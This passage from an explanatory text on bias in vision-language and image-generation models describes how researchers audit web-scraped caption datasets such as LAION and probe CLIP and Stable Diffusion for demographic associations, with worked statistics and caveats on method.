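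HCR(t) = 100 × (number of captions scoring above t) / (number of captions sampled)

A caption counted if any of its three scores exceeded t, which was set at 0.5. The rate was 0.298 percent in LAION-400M and 0.344 percent in LAION-2B, an increase of 15 percent. Birhane and colleagues report a more cautious increase of about 12 percent, which compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's.

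Birhane and colleagues present this as a result of making the dataset larger, but they mention another possible explanation, which is that LAION also loosened its CLIP filter between the two releases. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that an audit of one release is a poor guide to the next. Applying the rate in LAION-400M to LAION-2B would have predicted at most 7.1 million such captions, but the sample from LAION-2B implies between 7.9 and 8.6 million.

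The rate also combines different kinds of text. Pysentimiento gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a political headline about illegal immigrants and 0.97 to what looks like a caption from a fetish site. These probably come from sites with different caption conventions, and a single percentage can't show how much each kind of text contributes.

### Labelling the paired images

An audit of text alone can make a dataset look balanced when its pictures are not. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that the creators of Conceptual 12M, a larger successor to Conceptual Captions, compared demographic words in their captions and found no large differences. That check could not show who appears in pictures whose captions name no group.

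Checking only the images, conversely, can miss hateful captions. Birhane and colleagues compared their text scores with LAION's NSFW classifier, which detects explicit images from the picture alone. About 6.3 percent of the images it rated unsafe had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24 percent of those it rated safe. But far more images were rated safe, and together with the overall rate of 0.344 percent, these figures imply that roughly two thirds of the probably hateful captions accompanied images rated safe. Some of the captions described sexual violence against women, although the pictures were inoffensive.

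#### How Girrbach and colleagues labelled 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues worked with the roughly 91 percent of LAION-400M's images that they could still download in 2022. They used an object detector to draw a box around each person. A human checked a sample of 200 images and found that 82.5 percent had correct boxes, 10 percent had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5 percent had at least one person without a box. The researchers then discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

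To label gender, they first used three vision-language models to sort 3 million of the boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and trained a smaller classifier on most of them. Its labels matched the models' on 97.2 percent of the boxes set aside for testing. They then ran the classifier on the whole dataset.

The researchers used a similar method for race and ethnicity, but began by searching the alt text for words linked to each of seven groups, such as country names. The resulting classifier gave the expected label for 87.4 percent of its test images, but these were the easy cases, because all three models had already agreed on them. Marking also affects the labels, because the classifier learned what each group looks like from pictures whose captions mention ethnicity.

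Comparing the labels with human judgement is a better test. Two people labelled 648 images, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For race and ethnicity, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a human and was 0.654 between the two humans, so the classifier agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. For gender, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

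#### The objection that the labels are subjective

A label such as "Middle Eastern" records how someone looks to a stranger rather than their identity, and a kappa of 0.654 means that strangers often disagree. Limiting gender to two categories also leaves out non-binary people. Girrbach and colleagues accept these limits but argue that models learn stereotypes from visible cues, so an auditor needs to measure perceived race and gender to trace those stereotypes. They use the labels only for statistics about groups, and release the race and gender labels only on request. They also concede that automatic labelling risks making one set of social norms look like objective fact.

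This is a reasonable defence of using perceived labels, but it doesn't address errors that depend on the scene. Random mistakes mostly make groups look more alike. But if a classifier is more likely to call a man Middle Eastern when he is standing next to soldiers, the audit will find men labelled Middle Eastern near words for violence even if many of them are from somewhere else. Human judges may make the same mistake, so good agreement with them doesn't rule out this error.

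#### Other choices in labelling

Auditors also have to decide what to do when an image doesn't show enough to choose a label. In LAION-400M, the classifier marked race or ethnicity as unclear in more than half of the boxes. *MONET* (2026), which describes a newer dataset for text-to-image models, reports an audit of about 5 million images in which a model had to name visible evidence before choosing a label, and otherwise answered "unknown". This should reduce guessing. But if the evidence is clearer for some groups than for others, the groups with less obvious cues will be labelled "unknown" more often and will look rarer than they are.

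A caption can also name something the picture doesn't show. For example, a caption may mention a house when the photograph shows only the people who live there. Basu and colleagues collected about 600 images for each of their 20 things and had three people judge whether the thing was visible in each image. Classifiers trained on these judgments reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without this training. Using CLIP to check LAION has a further drawback, because CLIP was already used to help choose the dataset's image-caption pairs.

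The labelling model should not see the caption, or its labels may repeat the association being studied. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) includes a check in which a model answers yes-or-no questions from the image alone, with instructions to ignore any caption text and outside knowledge.

Even a good detector makes many mistakes in a dataset this large. The CommonPool team blurred faces with a detector that had found about 90 percent of faces in their own comparison. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it still missed real faces in at least 100 million images. A uniform miss rate does little damage to a co-occurrence count, but a detector that misses one group more often than another can bias the count. Girrbach and colleagues therefore tested their detector separately by gender,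 ethnicity and skin tone. They found only small differences, which ran in opposite directions in their two test sets.

### Comparing with a baseline

If men are more common than women in the whole dataset, they will probably be more common in pictures with crime words too. Girrbach and colleagues therefore measured the relative change in each group's share:

Δ = (group's share of images with the word) / (group's share of all images) − 1

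A Δ of 1 means that the group's share doubles, and −0.5 means that it halves. In LAION-400M, about 42 percent of the boxes show men and 35 percent show women, so men make up 42/77, or 54.5 percent, of the people with a clear gender. For captions with crime words, Δ for men was 0.57. Starting from 54.5 percent, that gives

0.545 × (1 + 0.57) = 0.86

so men would appear in 86 percent of the crime-word images. This is a slight overestimate if the baseline counts images instead of boxes, because the numbers of men-only and women-only images are closer to equal. An even split would give 79 percent.

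The share of Middle Eastern people rose by 206 percent and that of Black people by 51 percent. The increases were smaller for Southeast Asian (20 percent), Latino (19 percent) and South Asian people (13 percent), while the shares of White and East Asian people each fell by 22 percent.

These percentages are hard to compare across groups of different sizes. If a group makes up 2 percent of the images, its share can triple and still reach only 6 percent. Men's share starts at 54.5 percent, so it could rise by at most about 83 percent, even if every crime-word image showed a man. An audit should therefore give each group's actual share as well as the relative change.

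Girrbach and colleagues also scored the sentiment of the captions with VADER, leaving out captions with a neutral score of zero. Among the rest, 33 percent of captions for men were negative, compared with 21 percent for women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of any racial or ethnic group, at 40 percent. Other sentiment classifiers showed the same pattern. This result overlaps with the crime-word finding, since a caption that contains "terrorist" or "murderer" is likely to score as negative.

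The 2021 word search lacks a comparable baseline. Its 34 percent for "Desi" looks extreme next to LAION's statement that less than 1 percent of its images were explicit, but LAION tested images, while the audit searched for words. The right baseline would be the share of all LAION-400M captions and addresses that contain one of the same seven terms.

#### Baselines from outside the dataset

An auditor can also compare a dataset with the real world. Basu and colleagues did this for eight things with usable statistics, including houses, cars and beaches. They counted a country as overrepresented if its share in the captions was at least 1.5 times its real-world share, and as underrepresented if it was less than two thirds of its real-world share. On average, 34 percent of countries were underrepresented in Re-LAION and 32 percent were overrepresented. The United States, the United Kingdom and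 Canada together supplied 48 percent of the captions with a known location across Re-LAION, DataComp-1B (a filtered subset of CommonPool) and Conceptual 12M, while African countries supplied 3.8 percent.

This kind of baseline shows whether the whole dataset is skewed. It is less useful for finding concept entanglement, because a model learns only from the dataset, not from the real-world figures. If a country is rare in the data, a model may draw it badly, but that doesn't mean the country's name adds poverty or crime to the image.

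The words that appear with a country's name are more informative than how often the name appears. Norway is more common than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its pictures are less varied. Basu and colleagues found that captions for Norway were mostly about mountains, scenery and bridges, while those for Mexico covered a wider range of subjects, including the police and migrants. The difference could come from travel sites writing about Norway and news sites writing about Mexico, but counts that pool all the sites can't confirm this.

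### Splitting the counts by source site

A pooled count can show a strong association even when the word makes no difference on any individual kind of site. Suppose news sites supply 10 percent of a dataset's pictures of people, but 90 percent of those with crime words in their captions. Suppose also that a certain group makes up 10 percent of the people in news pictures and 2 percent of those elsewhere, whether or not the caption mentions crime. The group's share is then

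- in all pictures: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%
- in crime-word pictures: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

The relative change is +229 percent, larger than the figure for Middle Eastern people in LAION-400M. These numbers are invented, but crime words are typical of news captions, so some of the real increase could have arisen this way. A model trained on the pooled captions would learn the link regardless of how it arose. The split matters for repairing the dataset because, in this example, removing one site's crime captions would achieve little, while changing the mix of sites would help.

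Neither published audit reports how often a feature appears with a word on each kind of site, which is needed to confirm pooling. Buschek and Thorp counted pairs by site without looking at particular words. Hong and colleagues sorted websites into categories to find out which sites pass the CLIP filter. They warn that a group's pass rate could depend on whether its pictures come from sites with established alt-text practices, but say that this is infeasible to assess across CommonPool.

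The main obstacle is that the web addresses Schuhmann and colleagues provide may lead only to an image host. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the same difficulty in respecting site owners' requests not to have their content used. The developers of this openly documented AI model could apply the requests to MINT-1T, which records the address of the original page, but not to datasets that record only an image host.

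An auditor of LAION can still partly split the dataset by source. Some image addresses belong to a single company, such as a stock-photo agency, so their source is fairly certain. The auditor can count these separately and group the general hosting servers together. For a full split, the auditor would have to search Common Crawl's records for the pages that contained each image link. Guessing the type of site from the caption's wording is easier, but it would be circular in a study of how different sites write captions.

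### Checking a sample by hand

Reading a sample of the retrieved captions shows how many use the word in the intended sense. Hong and colleagues discovered this way that "black" and "white" mostly described clothing. To find what the search missed, the auditor has to read captions chosen at random from the whole dataset, as Basu and colleagues did with 5,000. This becomes impractical for rare words, because if a term appears in one caption in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 will probably contain none.

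A sample of a few hundred is enough to catch large errors. If 180 out of 200 captions use the word as intended, the true proportion is probably between about 85 and 94 percent. But the auditor needs a sample of that size for every group and every kind of site, since the error rate in a small group can be much higher than the overall rate. Girrbach and colleagues spread their 648 images over both genders and all their racial and ethnic categories. If they divided the images evenly, each racial or ethnic group had fewer than a hundred, which makes the check much weaker for a single figure such as the 206 percent increase for Middle Eastern people.

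Human checkers also make mistakes. In Basu and colleagues' study, two workers agreed on whether an image showed the thing named in the caption only 84 percent of the time, on average. Girrbach and colleagues found that gender labels from several models differed from the human labels in 10 to 13 percent of cases in FACET, a standard test set. When they looked at the pictures, some of the human labels seemed wrong. It's therefore best to have at least two people label each item without seeing the classifier's answer, and to report how often they agree.

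Hong and colleagues decided not to look at the images paired with the five explicit captions containing words like "teen". Viewing child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime, so auditors who check captions like these by hand have to read only the text.

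## Testing a trained model for unwanted associations

A probe is a test that measures which concepts a trained model associates. Testers need probes because a dataset audit shows only what a model could have learned. Outsiders have to rely on probes for models such as the original CLIP, whose training data OpenAI never released.

Testers can choose from four kinds of probe, depending on their access to the model. Label ranking and embedding association tests need the model's embeddings, and model inversion also needs its weights. Counting features in generated images needs only the ability to send prompts, so it is the only one of the four that works on a closed commercial image generator.

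### Ranking a neutral label against a specific one

CLIP labels a picture with the candidate text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. A tester can include a neutral text, such as "a photo of a person", among the candidates and see which people's pictures get that label. If caption writers mostly mention race when someone isn't white, pictures of white people should get the neutral label more often.

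In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) ran this test on the most downloaded version of CLIP. They used 86,744 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs with similar numbers of people from seven racial or ethnic groups. They compared the neutral text with seven labels of the form "a photo of a Black person", and counted a face as unmarked if the neutral text matched it better than all seven labels did. They then did the same with labels for two genders and nine age ranges.

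The neutral text scored higher than the race labels for 47.9 percent of White faces, but for at most 5.0 percent of faces in each of the Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino groups. The detailed results give a maximum of 16.8 percent for groups other than White because they include Middle Eastern faces, which the abstract leaves out. The neutral text scored higher than the gender labels for 26.7 percent of male faces and 15.2 percent of female faces.

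Age made an even bigger difference. The neutral text was a better match than text giving an age for 59.0 percent of people in their thirties (57.9 percent in the detailed results), 6.7 percent of those over 70 and less than 1 percent of children under 10. Among people in their fifties, it was the better match for 47.4 percent of men but only 25.3 percent of women. The gap was reversed among teenagers, at 12.3 percent of boys and 20.7 percent of girls. When the alternative text gave a gender instead, the neutral text was the better match for 31.1 percent of teenage boys and 13.3 percent of teenage girls. CLIP therefore tended to match teenage girls with their gender more often than boys, and with their age less often.

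These results fit the idea that CLIP learned from captions that mark some groups and not others, but they can't confirm it. "White" in web captions mostly describes clothing, so pooling could make "a photo of a White person" a poor match for white faces. The age result could also depend on how well each label fits. A baby clearly fits the label "between 0 and 2 years old", while a man of 38 looks much like a man of 42, so the neutral text may outscore every age label for him.

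#### The 2024 replication

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* repeated the test with the same version of CLIP on three collections of faces. Two contain real photographs and the third, CausalFace, is synthetic. This time the neutral text was compared only with the one label that matched the person. The table gives the percentage of faces for which the neutral text scored higher.

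| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.15 | 54.12 | 32.58 |
| Black | 1.00 | 3.92 | 2.89 |
| Asian | 0.05 | 3.88 | 4.07 |
| Male | 2.90 | 0.00 | 20.84 |
| Female | 6.63 | 0.00 | 11.59 |

The racial gap appeared in all three collections, although its size depended on the photographs. The gender gap, with men having the higher rate, appeared only in UTKFace. In FairFace, the neutral text never ranked first for either gender, even though Wolfe and Caliskan had used the same model and collection.

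The wording most likely explains the zeros. Wolfe and Caliskan used "a photo of a male person", which few people would write in a caption. A more natural competitor, such as "a photo of a man", could easily beat the neutral text every time. The replication left out people under 20, but that can't explain the zeros, because the neutral text had won for 8.5 percent of women in their thirties in the original test. Having fewer competing labels should have helped the neutral text.

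#### Choosing the labels

The number of labels affects the result, as does their wording. In the original test, the neutral text had to score higher than seven labels for race but only two for gender, so the 47.9 and 26.7 percent figures are not comparable. One extra label can change the outcome, as OpenAI found when it added "child" in an early test of CLIP. A tester should therefore fix the label set before comparing groups, try several natural wordings and report the result for each.

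### Embedding association tests

An embedding association test measures whether one set of things lies closer than another to a chosen idea. It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test in psychology, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words and pictures. The tester picks two target sets, X and Y, such as pictures of flowers and pictures of insects. The tester also picks two attribute sets, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target item w gets a score:

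s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that w lies closer to A than to B. The effect size d compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose the flowers have a mean score of 0.03, the insects have a mean of −0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.025. Then d is 0.04 / 0.025, or 1.6. That is a very strong effect, since d can't go much above 2 when the sets are the same size. But the mean scores differ by only 0.04, so a large d means that the two sets of scores overlap little, even if their averages are close.

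*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* reports 26 such tests on each of 131 CLIP models. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, and musical instruments more than weapons, with average effect sizes above 1. These comparisons are useful for checking that the test works. The results for social groups were weaker and varied more between models.

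The test associated younger people more with pleasantness when it used text, but older people when it used images, so a tester who ran only one version would have missed the reversal. The choice of words also matters. When the researchers switched to words that people had rated for pleasantness, the variance of the text-only results fell by about a third.

The training dataset was the best predictor of the effect size, while the model's design, the model's size and the amount of training data had no significant effect. Models trained on LAION had effect sizes about 0.33 higher than models trained on Conceptual 12M, whose builders had replaced people's names with a general word. This suggests that the data is a source of the bias, but the datasets differ in their pictures as well as their captions.

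#### Testing one concept at a time

Many concepts have no natural opposite to serve as Y. A single-category version of the test scores one item w on its own:

es(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together)

The attributes don't have to be about pleasantness, and other researchers have used association tests to measure sexual objectification.

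In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores predict a model's search results. In one experiment, they took 1,000 face pictures from each of six groups, such as Black women and Asian men, and scored each picture against 25 very positive and 25 very negative words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest matches from about 20,000 short sentences, and averaged the pleasantness ratings of the words in them. Across 114 comparisons of this general kind, on three models, the average correlation between the test scores and the search results was 0.83, though it was much lower in some cases, such as 0.51 for Asian men in one model.

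The correlation is high partly because the test and the search use the same embeddings. The result supports using association tests to predict what a search will return, but it provides little evidence about image generators, which the experiments did not include.

Raw similarities are less reliable than these scores because one group's pictures can match any text about a person better than another's. In the 2024 study of CausalFace, for example, Asian women's faces scored higher than other groups' with neutral prompts, and Black men's scored lower. The researchers therefore subtracted each face's neutral score before comparing groups on words such as "friendly". An association test largely avoids the problem because a face that scores higher with every text gains equally on A and B.

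### Model inversion

Inversion searches for a picture that CLIP would match to a given prompt. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to increase

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − αTV(x) − β‖x‖₁

Here x is the picture, p is the prompt, and V and T are CLIP's image and text networks. A is a small random change, such as a shift in position or colour, which prevents the search from settling on a pattern that works only for one exact arrangement of pixels. The last two terms penalise noise, with TV measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ. CLIP did not change during the search, which took 3,400 steps and raised the picture's resolution from 64 to 224 pixels.

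The researchers ran the generated pictures through Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which flags explicit images. It flagged pictures generated from innocuous prompts, including "A beautiful landscape" and "The map of the African continent". The landscape prompt produced a flagged picture in three attempts. The words closest to that prompt in CLIP's embedding space were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", so a tester who looked only at the text embeddings would have missed the problem. The words closest to the flagged picture, however, included sexual insults.

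They then inverted the names of nine celebrities 100 times each, using three CLIP models of the same design trained on different data. The table gives averages calculated from their counts.

| Training data | Flagged pictures per 100, five women | Flagged pictures per 100, four men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 66 | 14 |
| LAION-400M | 37 | 11 |
| LAION-2B | 17 | 11 |

Individual counts varied widely around the averages. With OpenAI's model, the counts for the five women ranged from 9 to 94. The woman whose count was 9 had a count of 50 with the LAION-400M model, so an association with one name can depend heavily on the dataset. The men's names provide a baseline for how often the method produces flagged pictures for famous people in general.

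The safety checker uses embeddings from another OpenAI CLIP model, so it may be more likely to flag pictures optimised for OpenAI's CLIP than pictures optimised for the LAION models. This complicates comparisons between OpenAI's dataset and LAION's, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two LAION models in the same way. The lower rate for LAION-2B is surprising, since Birhane and colleagues found a higher rate of hateful captions in that dataset than in LAION-400M. A general measure of harmful text evidently doesn't predict what a model will associate with a particular name.

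Kazemi and colleagues also tested for gender bias. Of 100 pictures for "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 as showing a man. It classified all 100 pictures for a nurse as showing a woman. But the second model may share the first one's associations. If it links nurses with women, it could classify a picture as showing a woman because of the uniform.

An inverted picture is not a copy of anything in the training data, and Kazemi and colleagues caution that CLIP may not show the same behaviour in ordinary use. Inversion is therefore best for finding associations that nobody thought to test. If the dataset is public, a tester can then search its captions for the name or phrase.

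### Counting features in images generated from neutral prompts

The CLIP results above come from models whose data and designs date from 2021 to 2023. For more recent image generators, the most direct test is to generate many images from a prompt that does not specify a feature and count how often that feature appears.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Each model generated 400 images for each of four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable. A program called DeepFace then estimated each person's gender, race and age. The table gives the percentage of people DeepFace classified as men.

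| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| an individual | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| a person | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| someone | 27.5 | 0.5 |

Overall, 70.6 percent of the people GPT Image generated were men, and 93.7 percent of those Gemini generated were women. DeepFace classified about 96 percent of the people from both models as white. The average estimated age was 31.7 years for GPT Image and 26.5 for Gemini.

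With 400 images, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the differences between GPT Image's prompts. A tester who tried only "a human being" would have reported that GPT Image almost never draws a woman unless asked to, while one who tried only "someone" would have reported that it draws women by default. The word "photorealistic" may also affect the results, because it describes drawings and computer graphics that look like photographs and could pull in associations from sites that show digital art.

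These results come from tests of finished products, so prompt rewriting or later training could have caused them instead of the captions. Balestri suggests that Gemini's preference for women could be an overcorrection of an earlier male bias, but he had no way to test this from outside.

A neutral prompt shows only what the model generates by default. To tell whether captions in the training data name the alternative or leave it out, a tester should also prompt for the alternative by name and count how often it appears.

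#### Changing one word

A tester can measure an association more directly by adding one word to a neutral prompt. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing" and then put an emotion word before "person". Each of eight openly available models generated 1,000 faces for each of seven versions of the prompt, 56,000 in total. Words for negative emotions, such as "sad" and "fearful", shifted the faces toward white, middle-aged men, even though none of these words refers to race, age or gender.

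The study also counted combinations of attributes. Young Black women made up 1.3 percent of the faces from the neutral prompt, about a quarter of what an unbiased generator would produce. Separate counts for race, gender and age would not have revealed how rare they were.

A test result for one version of a model may not apply to another. Developers often release faster versions that need fewer denoising steps, and *DefaultShift* (2026) compares several of these with the originals on 32 occupation prompts. Turbo increased gender bias and changed the mix of skin tones, while LCM and Lightning left gender bias almost unchanged. Testers should therefore probe the exact version people will use.

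### Backgrounds and objects that give the answer away

Photographs of men and photographs of women tend to differ in what they show besides the people. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four photograph collections that researchers use to test models for gender bias. They balanced the number of men and women, blacked out the people and trained a classifier to guess each person's gender from the rest of the image. This classifier was right 58 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A classifier that received only a list of the objects in the picture was right 71 to 81 percent of the time.

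They then tested whether these clues affect bias scores. For CLIP, they searched each collection with prompts such as "A photo of a doctor" and took the 1,000 closest pictures. They measured the imbalance as

MaxSkew = the larger of log(share of men / 0.5) and log(share of women / 0.5)

The score is 0 for an even split and about 0.41 if three quarters of the pictures show men. They then altered the photographs without making anyone's gender harder to recognise, and recalculated it. For the version of CLIP that Wolfe and Caliskan had tested, slightly blurring the background changed the score by 43 percent in one of the four collections. Hiding a tenth of the objects changed it by 16.6 percent on average across all four.

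Models that answer questions about pictures were even more sensitive, and their bias scores changed by up to 175 percent after slight blurring. Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model in its group to the second most biased when the researchers hid objects with black patches. Some of these percentages are large because the original scores were small, and the patches themselves could affect a model. Still, a ranking that changes this easily is a poor basis for choosing a model.

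Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score with its sensitivity to such changes. For example, they would trust a score of 0.05 that moves by 10 percent more than a score of 0.03 that moves by 50 percent. But even if the second score rose by 50 percent, it would only reach 0.045, the same as the first score after a 10 percent fall. The second model could still be less biased, so a tester should report the score and its sensitivity separately.

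The background can also be part of what a tester wants to find. If a model links "nurse" to hospital corridors and the corridors to women, the association between "nurse" and women is real and will affect what users see. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model is responding to the person's gender and try to repair a direct link between "nurse" and women.

Cropping pictures to the face removes the background but leaves other differences, such as expression. CausalFace addresses this by changing one attribute of a synthetic face at a time. In the 2024 study, making a face smile changed CLIP's scores on social traits more than making it older did, and changing the lighting had about as much effect as changing the age. If the women in a photograph collection smile more than the men, a difference in scores caused by smiling could look like one caused by gender. Synthetic faces can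 also have flaws, so nine people checked each attribute of every picture in CausalFace.

### Errors in the counting

A classifier's mistakes matter most for rare groups. Suppose 1 percent of the people in a set of generated images belong to a group, and the classifier is right 97 percent of the time for members and non-members alike. It will assign this share to the group:

0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 3.9%

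The group would look almost four times as common as it is, but the error would hardly matter for a group that made up half the images.

Wei and colleagues checked their classifier before relying on it. On real photographs it was right 97 percent of the time for gender, 90 percent for race and 73 percent for age. They also tested it on faces generated from prompts that specified gender, race and age. This matters because generated faces can differ from real ones, but the test assumes that the models drew what the prompts asked for.

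The classifier did poorly on Latino and Indian faces, so the researchers merged these with Middle Eastern faces into one category called "Others". Nineteen human raters recognised White, Black and Asian faces 89 to 97 percent of the time but often confused the other three groups. Merging made the counts more reliable, but it means the study can't detect an association with any one of those groups.

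Balestri treated DeepFace's labels as consistent estimates rather than ground truth, and his skin-tone measurements support that caution. For the prompt "a person", about 71 percent of Gemini's images fell in the third category or darker on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, compared with about 6 percent of GPT Image's. Yet DeepFace classified nearly everyone from both models as white. Some of the people in Gemini's images might look Latino or Middle Eastern to a human viewer. The skin-tone figures are also imperfect, because the women in the images often wore blush or warm-toned makeup, which made their skin measure as darker.

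A count can also go wrong before classification begins. Wei and colleagues discarded every image in which their software found no face and generated a replacement. They discarded the most images for prompts with the word "fearful", because several models often drew people covering their faces with both hands. Their results for fear therefore describe only people whose faces were visible. A tester should report how many images the software rejected for each prompt and look through a sample of them.

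## Checking whether the captions caused the model's association

Suppose an audit finds that most pictures captioned "mechanic" show men, and a probe finds that an image generator trained on those pictures draws male mechanics. Together, these results don't prove that the captions caused the bias. Most mechanics are men, so a scraped dataset would contain mostly male mechanics whatever the captions said. Early versions of Stable Diffusion also used CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, and the association may have come from the private dataset OpenAI used to train CLIP. The settings used to generate the pictures can also change the result.

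An auditor can get better evidence about the cause by comparing the model's output with captions that resemble the prompt, or by checking whether the dataset's counts predict the bias across many words. The most direct and most expensive test is to retrain the model on the same pictures with different captions.

### Comparing the output with captions that resemble the prompt

Image generators often seem to exaggerate the imbalances in their training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar investigated why this happens with gender and occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). They chose 62 occupations and put each into four prompts. For a mechanic, these were "A photo of the face of a mechanic", "A portrait photo of a mechanic", "A photo of a mechanic smiling" and "A photo of a mechanic at work". Each model generated 500 images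 for each prompt about each occupation.

For comparison, the researchers searched the English captions of LAION-5B for each occupation and took a random sample of 500 image-caption pairs. They kept only images with a single face and used CLIP to label the person's gender, dropping any label with a probability below 0.9. Seven people checked 200 of the images, and CLIP's label matched the majority's judgment for 98 percent of them.

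They measured amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. A is positive when the output is further from an even split than the training data, and negative when it is closer.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the gender imbalance by an average of 12.57 percentage points when the baseline was all captions that mention the occupation. But 59.5 percent of those captions stated a gender, and the prompts never did. Seshadri and colleagues counted first names and pronouns as stating a gender, along with words such as "woman" and "male". They recalculated the average using only captions that didn't state a gender, then using the 500 captions per occupation whose wording was closest to the prompt, and then with both restrictions.

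| Training captions in the baseline | SD 1.4, all prompts | SD 1.5, all prompts | SD 1.4, "face" prompt | SD 1.4, "portrait" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Those that don't state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Those closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4 disappeared, although neither the model nor its images had changed.

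#### Why leaving out gendered captions matters

The drop from 12.57 to 8.66 points comes from marking. In the training data, 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics stated gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 mechanics in the pictures are women. Then

- women without a gender word in the caption: 200 × 0.32 = 64
- men without a gender word in the caption: 800 × 0.70 = 560
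- women's share of the bare captions: 64 / 624 = 10.3 percent

Suppose the model draws women in 10 percent of its pictures of a mechanic. It then amplifies the imbalance by |10 − 50| − |20 − 50|, or 10 points, relative to all the captions. Relative to the bare captions, which look like its prompt, the figure is only |10 − 50| − |10.3 − 50|, or 0.3 points, so the model closely matches those captions.

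In the real training sample, women made up 17.6 percent of mechanics, so at the same marking rates they would make up about 8.9 percent of the bare captions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women in 1.6 percent of its pictures for the "face" prompt and in almost none for the "portrait" and "smiling" prompts. When the pictures are compared with the bare captions instead of the whole sample, the amplification for the "face" prompt falls from 16 points to about 7, so marking explains roughly half of it. For the "at work" prompt, however, 35.3 percent of the mechanics were women, about four times their estimated share of the bare captions.

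The pattern for mechanics held across occupations. Captions tended to state that someone was a woman less often where women were more common in the pictures (a correlation of −0.458). However, names count as stating gender, so some of these captions identify a person rather than point out an exception.

Researchers still make the simpler comparison. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of bias research, illustrates amplification with a figure from Seshadri and colleagues, in which women are 25 percent of the engineers in the training data but only 10 percent of those in the generated images. The original paper uses this example to introduce the opposite point, because women are also 10 percent of the engineers whose captions don't state gender. These percentages are only illustrative. In the detailed results, women were 20.6 percent of the engineers in the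 training sample and at most 2.6 percent of those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated.

#### Why similar wording matters

The same word can also refer to different people in captions and prompts. A random sample of captions containing "president" included the presidents of Planned Parenthood, a local business association and a cricket board. Given the prompt "A photo of the face of a president", Stable Diffusion generated heads of state, often American ones. The captions closest to the prompt were also mostly about heads of state, so they made a fairer comparison than the random sample.

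Seshadri and colleagues found these captions with Sentence-BERT, which produces sentence embeddings. They avoided CLIP because Stable Diffusion already uses it, and CLIP's own associations could have influenced which captions they chose. The average cosine similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704. Sentence-BERT may also be biased, so this method could favour captions that fit a stereotype and make Stable Diffusion seem to reflect its training data more closely than it does.

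The researchers also used the training captions themselves as prompts, generating 10 images for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because many of the captions stated a gender, which the model drew correctly 98.4 percent of the time. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points, still far below the original 12.57.

#### What the comparison leaves open

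The averages exclude any occupation that leans toward women in the training data and toward men in the output, or the reverse. Five occupations switched direction with every prompt in both versions of the model. Supervisors, for example, were 65.2 percent women in the training sample but between 4.8 and 18.3 percent in the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Surgeons went the other way, from 30.2 percent women in training to more than 67 percent in the images from three of the four prompts. The averages therefore omit some of the largest gaps between the data and the model. Changing the baseline can also change which occupations switch direction, so the four averages may not cover exactly the same occupations.

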